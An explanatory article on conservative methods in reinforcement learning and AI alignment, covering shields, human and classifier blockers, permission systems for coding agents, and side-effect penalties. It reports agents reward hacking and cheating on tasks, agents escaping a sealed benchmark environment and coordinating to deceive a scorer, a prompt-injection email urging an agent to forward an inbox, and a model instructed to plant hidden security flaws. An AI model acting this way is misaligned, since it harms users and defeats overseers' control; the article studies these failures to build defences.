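# Conservatism in reinforcement learning and AI alignment

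## What a conservative agent is and which failures it is meant to limit

In reinforcement learning and AI alignment, conservatism means restricting an AI system to actions that someone responsible for it already accepts, or to actions close to those. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. A conservative agent will pass over some plans that would have worked better than the familiar ones. Designers have a reason to accept this loss when they cannot trust the agent's judgement of unfamiliar plans, either because the agent predicts the results of those plans badly or because the goal they gave it only roughly matches what they want.

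Some conservative methods amount to a list of forbidden commands, others penalise unusual behaviour, and at least one is a set of theorems about an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Most start from an ordinary reinforcement learner and change one part of it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, called the reward. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and battery level, the action might be a turn of the wheels, and the reward might be one point per gram of dust collected. For a language model working on a coding task, the state is everything on the screen so far, the action is the next command, and the reward may come from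 automatic tests or human ratings. A policy is the rule, often partly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward.

The agent does not simply grab the largest immediate reward. Ordinary RL maximises value, the expected sum of present and future rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

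Here $r_0$ is the reward for the present action, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 2 three steps away counts for $2 \times 0.9^3 \approx 1.46$, more than a reward of 1 now. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) explains that an RL agent's planning comes from this sum. The agent can plan just as well for outcomes that nobody wanted, for example by learning an early step that brings no reward itself but makes a later cheat possible.

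Textbook RL often assumes that the agent sees the whole state. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the policy depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent also holds a collection of world-models, each a hypothesis that predicts the next observation and reward from the history and a possible next action. An agent of this kind chooses actions by their predicted value, so it chooses well only if the predictions are right and the reward is worth having.

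### Two failures

Distribution shift is a change that puts the agent in situations, or leads it to actions, unlike those it learned from. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an old parable in which the US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does remarkably well, but the researchers then notice that every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network had only learned to detect brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which differed because the slides for different bugs had been prepared on different days. Both learned rules fit the training data but fail when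 the weather or the slide preparation changes.

An RL agent is more exposed to this than a classifier because its own actions help determine what it encounters next. It also doesn't face its prediction errors at random, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, and an action can rank highest because its value is greatly overestimated.

Reward misspecification is a separate problem. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward that only approximates it. The true value of an outcome is how good it is by the designers' real wishes. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A simplified example is a vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dust, that tips out its bin and collects the same dust again. There is little room for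 reward hacking in chess, because winning is well defined, but there is much more in conversation. A chatbot trained on human ratings can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they would like to hear.

If an agent's predictions became perfect, distribution shift in those predictions would no longer cause harm, because no situation would surprise the agent. The harm from a misspecified reward, however, would probably get worse. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a video game agent rewarded by its score. If the agent finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, and a more capable agent is better at finding glitches. More data and computing power therefore help with distribution shift but can increase the harm from a misspecified reward.

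In practice the two often occur together, because the reward may come from a learned model or from people, and both are least reliable on things they have never seen. The Go program AlphaGo provided a harmless example of an unfamiliar strategy. In its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, it played a move, number 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. The move was no cause for concern because the reward in Go is exactly right. Farquhar and colleagues point out that where the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery, or it could be a bad strategy that scores well because the reward is inaccurate for such unusual behavior. A human overseer may be unable to tell which.

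### Reward hacking in current systems

These failures also occur outside toy examples. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. A Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives rates from the high end of the ranking, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

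*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios spanning 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled software that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The disk had more room, so the task was done by that narrow measure. These rates are quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is wide enough to make the order of the best models unclear but far too narrow to account for their gap with the worst. The rates also come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, and an agent's rate in everyday use could be quite different.

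Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Such behaviour is hard to count. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and therefore plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an automated monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

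People usually respond to a reward hack by changing the reward so that it no longer encourages the bad behaviour. This fixes loopholes one at a time, and only after someone has noticed them. Cohen and Hutter point out that if designers could define the set of all bad outcomes, they could program an agent to avoid them, but in a complicated enough environment they can't. Conservatism instead starts with the much smaller set of things that people already know to be acceptable.

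### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a version of this for what an AI system learns about its goal. The fullest account is *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A conservative concept is a simple rule that fits the examples and classifies as little else as possible as positive.

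A number example shows how the demands for simplicity and narrowness conflict. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it admits infinitely many cases, most of them nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits nine. "Primes from 3 to 19" is a little more complicated and admits seven. "Exactly 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible, but it is useless because it only lists the examples and gives no guidance on new cases. A conservative agent aims for a rule between these extremes.

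In the best-known example, an AI system sees five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and must then make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. An ordinary learner looks for the simplest rule that separates the two groups. If none of the five negative examples was poisonous, the rule doesn't need to mention poison, and a burrito containing botulinum toxin may pass. If the designers add a burrito with botulinum to the negative examples, the system might still permit ricin, and after a ricin example it might still permit radioactive iodine. A sufficiently narrow concept would exclude all of these, because the five good burritos contained no poison and a poisoned one differs from all of them. The designers would not have to think of each poison in advance.

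The concept has to cover actual burritos rather than pictures of them. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce the same photograph, so a concept defined over camera images would include both or neither, no matter how narrow it was.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the idea needed a separate mechanism. Christiano (2016) suggested that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky replied that this might still produce extreme results. If the negative examples were stale and the positive ones fresh, the system could make a burrito far fresher than any in the examples. Worse, it could learn to predict how people classify burritos and then build a strange object whose appearance makes them certain it is one. Yudkowsky conceded that with enough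 hypotheses Christiano's approach might be conservative in practice. The disagreement depends on whether the system has considered the relevant hypothesis ("a burrito can't be too fresh"), and Yudkowsky's preference for a direct restriction makes most sense for systems that might not have.

Giving a system a narrow goal does not restrict how it reaches that goal. It might make a normal burrito using untested molecular machines. Conservative planning also restricts the means, so the system would buy ingredients and cook them, because burritos are usually made that way. In Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a plan is conservative if it resembles plans on an existing approved list or chains of events that already occur in the environment. In another example, a system in a game engine has watched human players walk about and must now move a box across a room. Under a conservative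 plan, the system would stay on the ground even though it could fly.

With every method of this kind, if a restriction is what prevents a powerful optimiser from causing disaster, the optimiser will in effect search for flaws in it. Arbital raises the possibility that even a simple, narrow concept contains a few dangerous instances, and that a strong enough search for the best instance inside the boundary will find one of them. Narrowing the set of options reduces the number of bad ones but does not stop the agent from preferring those that remain.

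### The simplest rule, and why it fails

The most literal form of conservatism about actions is for the agent to take only actions that it has already seen a mentor, a trusted person or policy, take in the current state. Cohen and Hutter grant that this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment, such as a game on a tiny board, where there are finitely many states and the current state determines the probabilities of what happens next.

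The rule fails in environments where states rarely recur. If forty yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are about 1.1 trillion possible states. A mentor who acted once a second for a year would visit at most 32 million of them. In nearly every state, the agent would have no recorded action to draw on, so it would not be allowed to do anything. Describing a computer screen or a street takes far more than forty facts.

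The second objection is that the environment may change, so an action that was safe when a mentor demonstrated it may no longer be safe. For example, a mentor may have safely cleared a certain folder every Friday for months. If a colleague has since started keeping work there, the same command now destroys that work, even though the state looks the same.

The agent could avoid this problem by treating similar states as the same, but that would require a measure of similarity, and a learned measure can fail under distribution shift just as a learned prediction can. The tank network, in effect, treated two photographs as similar when they were equally bright. A workable form of conservatism therefore needs a definition of "close to accepted behaviour" and evidence that the agent can measure this closeness where its other estimates have become unreliable.

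### Acceptance beforehand and approval of each proposal

Acceptance can come before the agent has proposed anything. An overseer (the person, group or trusted system whose judgement the agent must respect) may list permitted actions, or a demonstrator may supply a record of behaviour. The agent may also rely on precedent, as in Cohen and Hutter, whose agent plans for the worst case among plausible world-models and, with high probability, does not itself cause certain kinds of event that have never happened before. In each case the past determines what is allowed, which excludes new ideas however good they are.

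With approval, an overseer rates each step the agent proposes before seeing its later consequences, and an action that no one has ever taken can pass if the overseer thinks it wise. *MONA* trains agents on such ratings.

Demonstrations protect against a disaster as long as the demonstrator avoids causing it, whereas approval protects against it only if the overseer recognises it in a proposal. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor might fail to spot that a long, intricate sequence of actions ends in catastrophe and yet be quite safe to copy, because a person would never stumble into anything so intricate. However, an overseer can often recognise a good new idea that they could not have thought of, and so could not have demonstrated. Arbital describes a mixed scheme in which a planner flags the unusual steps of its plan and refers only those to the user. This takes less of the user's attention,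 but the user must still judge the steps that are hardest to judge.

### Five actions

In this invented example, an agent has five possible actions. The first column of numbers comes from a trusted policy, which is the behaviour of someone relied on to avoid bad outcomes. The agent usually has only a learned imitation of that policy. The policy that designers actually keep an agent close to is called the base policy.

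| Action | Base-policy probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.300 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.099 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.001 | 6 | −30 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent sees only the proxy reward, not the true value. The two agree for four of the actions, so ordinary testing would not reveal a problem with the proxy. D is the reward hack, which the base policy takes once in a thousand times, perhaps because the demonstrator slipped or the imitation is imperfect. E is a good action that no one has tried, and it corresponds to move 37 in this example.

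A pure maximiser of the proxy picks D, expects 6, and gets −30. An agent that copies the base policy gets, on average,

$$0.600 \times 1 + 0.300 \times 2 + 0.099 \times 3 + 0.001 \times (-30) = 1.467.$$

D lowers the copier's average reward by only 0.03, because D is so rare. The copier never does better than the person it copies, and it never finds E.

The simplest rule is to record the base policy's actions in a state and then take the recorded action with the highest proxy reward. This rule does badly even if the state recurs very often. After 100 recorded actions, there is about a 10% chance that D is among them. After 1,000, the chance is about 63%, and once D is recorded, the agent picks it every time. More demonstrations make this agent more dangerous because the rule allows any action that has been recorded even once, however rare it is.

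The table illustrates mechanisms but can't be used to rank methods, because its numbers are made up and the ranking depends on a few of them. If D's true value were 6 instead of −30, the pure maximiser would beat every cautious alternative. Refusing to try anything new would look sensible if E were the harmful action.

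## Blocking or penalising actions before they are carried out

The most direct way to keep an agent from taking a harmful action is to make the action unavailable. If an overseer permits only A and B from the five-action table, the agent takes B and gets a true value of 2. It can't choose D, however high D's proxy reward, but it also can't choose C or E, which have true values of 3 and 5.

A fixed list of permitted actions suits few real tasks, because the harm in an action usually depends on the state. Opening a valve to fill a tank is fine when the tank is half empty but a mistake when it is nearly full. The set of permitted actions therefore has to change with the state, and computing it requires looking ahead, because blocking the valve once the tank overflows is too late.

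### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute such sets automatically. A shield is a program that stands between a reinforcement learner and its environment. To build one, an engineer supplies a rough model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The model can leave out most of the environment, but it must allow for everything the environment might do that could affect whether the rule is followed.

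Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to learn which water levels waste the least energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

The algorithm treats this as a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent, which picks the flows and tries to break the rule. Each position in the game combines the water level with how long the valve has held its setting, and the tank game has 602 positions. The algorithm finds the set $W$ of positions from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. In position $g$, after observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

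$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the position that action $a$ leads to. For the tank, this works out as a ban on opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, and in that time 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out.

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second approach works even with an agent that is already trained. But the agent may then keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, so the shield must stay in place permanently.

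A shield blocks an action only if the model shows that the action could lead to a violation, so with an accurate model the agent loses little capability. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank, and the shielded agents generally did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. In Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score. But in the larger grid world, several shielded versions settled on a roundabout path, and only one found the best route.

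All of these are small worlds that the researchers could model well. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state. Their guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the environment does something the model ruled out, the algorithm counts the game as won from then on, and the shield stops blocking anything. No one can prove anything about a world outside the model, but the protection therefore disappears under the kind of distribution shift that makes people want a conservative agent. Later work such as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment, which spares the engineer some work but makes the shield depend on that model's predictions.

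### A person who blocks, and a classifier that takes over

Many harms are hard to define formally. A driving instructor recognises a dangerous manoeuvre at once but could not write a rule that covers all of them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore used a person instead of a shield to block dangerous actions.

A person watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game, replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one before it reached the game, and penalised the agent. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the researchers set the Blocker's threshold low enough to block doubtful actions too.

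Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined one for each game. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. They picked events that the agent can still avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. Driving is harder, because some crashes become unavoidable well before they happen.

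In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from, including one trained to seek the forbidden zone.

Penalising catastrophes without blocking them worked much worse. The comparison agents lost a large amount of reward for each catastrophe but never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because an agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone no longer gathers experience of it. As its network continues to change, the agent gradually forgets what it learned and tries the zone again. In one trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

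The Blocker failed in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment in this game is a reward hack, because the character then repeats part of the first level, where the agent scores more than it would on the unfamiliar second level. An early Blocker kept deaths very low for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could move along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. The rate fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, or about one death every 10,000 frames, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

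The labour is a bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and $\rho$ the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But $\rho$ was low only because a beginner blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safer agent is therefore more expensive to supervise in this way, because the person has to wait so long to see it go wrong. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents may need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges,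 Saunders and colleagues put the figure at a year or more.

More recent systems automate more of this work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), which concerns learning in the physical world, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, and a person remains only as a backstop.

### Limits on a commercial cooling plant

Hard limits have also worked on real equipment. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an RL agent run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They rewarded the agent for low energy use. After long discussions with the building managers and the equipment company Trane, they imposed 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as a maximum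 water temperature.

Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions. It could enforce those limits exactly, because it could check a setting before sending it. The limits on measurements concern the future, so the program had to predict whether a combination would break them. Ten neural networks each made a forecast, and the program discarded any combination for which the average forecast plus one standard deviation crossed a limit. From the rest, it usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. The building's old rule-based controller took over again if no combination was left or if the program broke a limit by too much. Staff on either side could also switch the program off.

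The agent and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex, and it kept measurements within their limits about as often as the old controller did. The researchers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger compared with an ordinary plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

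Nobody knows how much more the agent would have saved with looser limits, because Luo and colleagues had no time to test variants. Some of the limits were certainly too tight. At times they contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. At other times they kept the agent from taking the same step as the old controller, even though the agent would have chosen it. The building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every condition in advance, and fixing the list took a lot of work with Trane.

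It also mattered which temperature a limit applied to. In one case, the maximum was 45°F at the main supply sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a supply temperature of 45°F, within the limit. Limiting the chiller setting itself to 45°F would have wasted energy without making anyone more comfortable.

The filter's reliability depended on its forecasts, and in early versions of the networks those forecasts did not depend on the proposed settings at all. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so its records contained little information about their effects, and a network could predict those records well from the state alone. Luo and colleagues discovered the problem, which ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

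### Permissions for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "run this program" or "send this message to this address". Software can inspect each call before it runs. To control these calls, developers mostly combine lists of permitted calls, requests for the user's approval, and a second model that approves or refuses calls.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed a language for writing such lists. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing messages to only one recipient. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the list allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on the chat service Slack, so a language model proposes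 adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

The language model that proposes these changes could be wrong or deceived, so a logic solver checks each proposal. If the new list permits nothing the old one did not, it takes effect at once. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that include planted instructions, 6% of the updates needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful on both. The guarantee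 covers only what the rules express, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for approval before every file change and shell command by default, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users soon tired of this, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes people who stop paying attention to what they approve. The alternative was a sandbox, a sealed-off area in which the agent can do little damage, but someone has to reconfigure it for each new capability.

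In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team plans so that a classifier reviews each call instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people were careless. But in a direct test, according to the website Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and are more interesting to read, although people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety.

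Checking actions before they are carried out can make an agent less capable by blocking acceptable actions and by making it wait for a person. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests. If that rate applied independently to every command, an agent that issued 200 commands would have a 55% chance of at least one false block. The agent can often try something else, so it may still complete the task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at one company using auto mode included a refusal, though some of those refusals were presumably correct. BestHub also reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

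Waiting for permission seems to have reduced output more. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. But adopters chose the feature and may already have been keener users, so permissions may not explain the whole difference.

### Penalising side effects

A hard limit needs a clear boundary between forbidden and permitted actions. A soft limit leaves every action available but subtracts a penalty from the scores of suspicious actions, so the agent still takes one if the benefit is large enough.

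Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced one such penalty in 2020, under the name attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer chooses a default action $a_0$, such as doing nothing, and a set of $N$ auxiliary goals that need not have anything to do with the task. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best value the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present it, the agent maximises

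$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,a_0)},$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward and the penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how much side effects count.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves it able to score 10 on one and 8 on the other. Walking round a locked room brings a reward of 3 and leaves those scores at 9 and 8, a total change of 1. Forcing the door brings a reward of 5 and leaves them at 2 and 14, a total change of 14. With $\lambda = 5$, walking round scores $3 - 5 \times 1/18 \approx 2.7$ and forcing the door scores $5 - 5 \times 14/18 \approx 1.1$, so the robot walks round. The penalty counts the rise from 8 to 14 as well as the fall from 10 to 2, so it also discourages an agent from gaining new powers. The hope is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary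 goals will usually have a large effect on what the designers care about, so the penalty will discourage harms they never listed.

Overman and Bayati point to three weaknesses. The designer has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, which is impractical outside small environments. There is also no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and no proven limit on how often the agent does harm.

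### Adjusting the penalty weight after each step

Their own method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any available judges, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks. With $q_i(s,a)$ as the score that judge $i$ gives an action, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|.$$

The agent has its own estimate $U(s,a)$ of how useful each action is, and picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$. The judges only need to see harmful actions as different from the default, and can disagree about what the agent should do.

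After each step, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. It then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the loss rate that the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful step raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe steps cancel one harmful step, so $\lambda$ holds steady when one step in twenty does harm.

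The guarantee requires the agent to be "eventually safe", meaning that if the weight $\lambda$ stays at or above some value for a fixed number of steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than some level. The proof requires that level to be at most $\alpha$. CCO meets the condition if there are finitely many states and actions and every action other than the default has a positive penalty. The agent then always takes the default when $\lambda$ is above some threshold $\bar\lambda$, which is safe because Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss.

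The rest of the proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss over the first $t+1$ steps equals $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. The weight can never rise above $\bar\lambda + \eta$, because beyond $\bar\lambda$ every step is safe and the weight falls. Therefore

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

If $\bar\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$, with the same $\alpha$ and $\eta$ as before, the limit is 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses, which is unusual for a guarantee about learned systems. It requires unbiased feedback. Random errors in the observed loss average out over time, but if a judge consistently overlooks a certain harm, the true loss rate can stay above the target permanently.

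The same equation shows that if the unrestricted agent would do harm more often than $\alpha$, the restricted agent does harm at a rate of $\alpha$ in the long run, because the weight $\lambda$ keeps falling during safe periods until harm happens again. In the five-action table, suppose A is the default and the judges' penalties are 1 for B, 2 for C, 10 for D and 4 for E. For any $\lambda$ between 1/6 and 1, the agent picks E, the good action that no list of familiar actions would include. But each safe step lowers $\lambda$, and once it is below 1/6 the agent picks D.

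Good judges at least make the intermediate values of $\lambda$ useful. If the judges gave D a penalty of only 1, the agent would never choose E, because it would take D, the reward hack, at every $\lambda$ below 5 and A, the default, from 5 upwards.

### Results on SWE-bench and MACHIAVELLI

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one, with the minimal patch as the default. In about half the cases, they secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each patch in ten separate calls, and each call included only the patch, the problem and four random files from the project.

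For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected share of problems solved if a developer used no judges and instead deployed the thorough patch on a random selection of problems and the minimal patch on the others, with the same rate of flawed patches.

| Setting | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved | Solved by random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
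| CCO, α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stays close to the target, as the theorem predicts. With its judges, CCO solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than random mixing would have, which suggests that the weaker model could barely tell a sabotaged patch from a clean one. At a 5% target, the system solves only about half as many problems as it does without restrictions.

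CCO does have an advantage over a fixed random mix when conditions change. In another test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% for a hundred problems. With a 5% target, CCO deployed flawed patches at a rate of 6.1% during that period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. CCO also did better than AUP with a fixed $\lambda$ in a small simulated world with alternating safe and dangerous seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, CCO earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP, because the fixed weight made AUP too cautious in the safe season.

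MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text adventure games that counts unethical acts such as lying, stealing and killing. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unrestricted agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a 15% target, CCO lowered the rate to 12.7% and earned 55.5, so the restriction apparently didn't reduce the reward. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. In the second game, *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target lowered the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter, from 435 to 332.

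These games are also an easier case than they look, because a language model counted the violations in every available action before the agent moved. Overman and Bayati used those counts both to choose the default and to calculate the loss. A designer with such a reliable judge could simply forbid the actions it flags. CCO would be more useful where people discover harm only after an action has been taken, but feedback in those cases is likely to be slower and less accurate.

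CCO's target also limits how often harm happens, but not how severe it is unless the loss measures severity. If the agent in the five-action table took D in 5% of steps and E in the rest, its average true value would be $0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times (-30) = 3.25$, better than any list of A, B and C. If D were worth −1,000 instead of −30, the average would be about −45, and the controller would still meet its target exactly. Overman and Bayati accept that CCO is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.

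## Learning from recorded behaviour without trusting untried actions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and takes no actions until training is over, whereas a shield or a human blocker supervises an agent that is already acting. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang mention health records and logs of human driving as sources of such data, in fields where learning by trial and error would be costly or dangerous.

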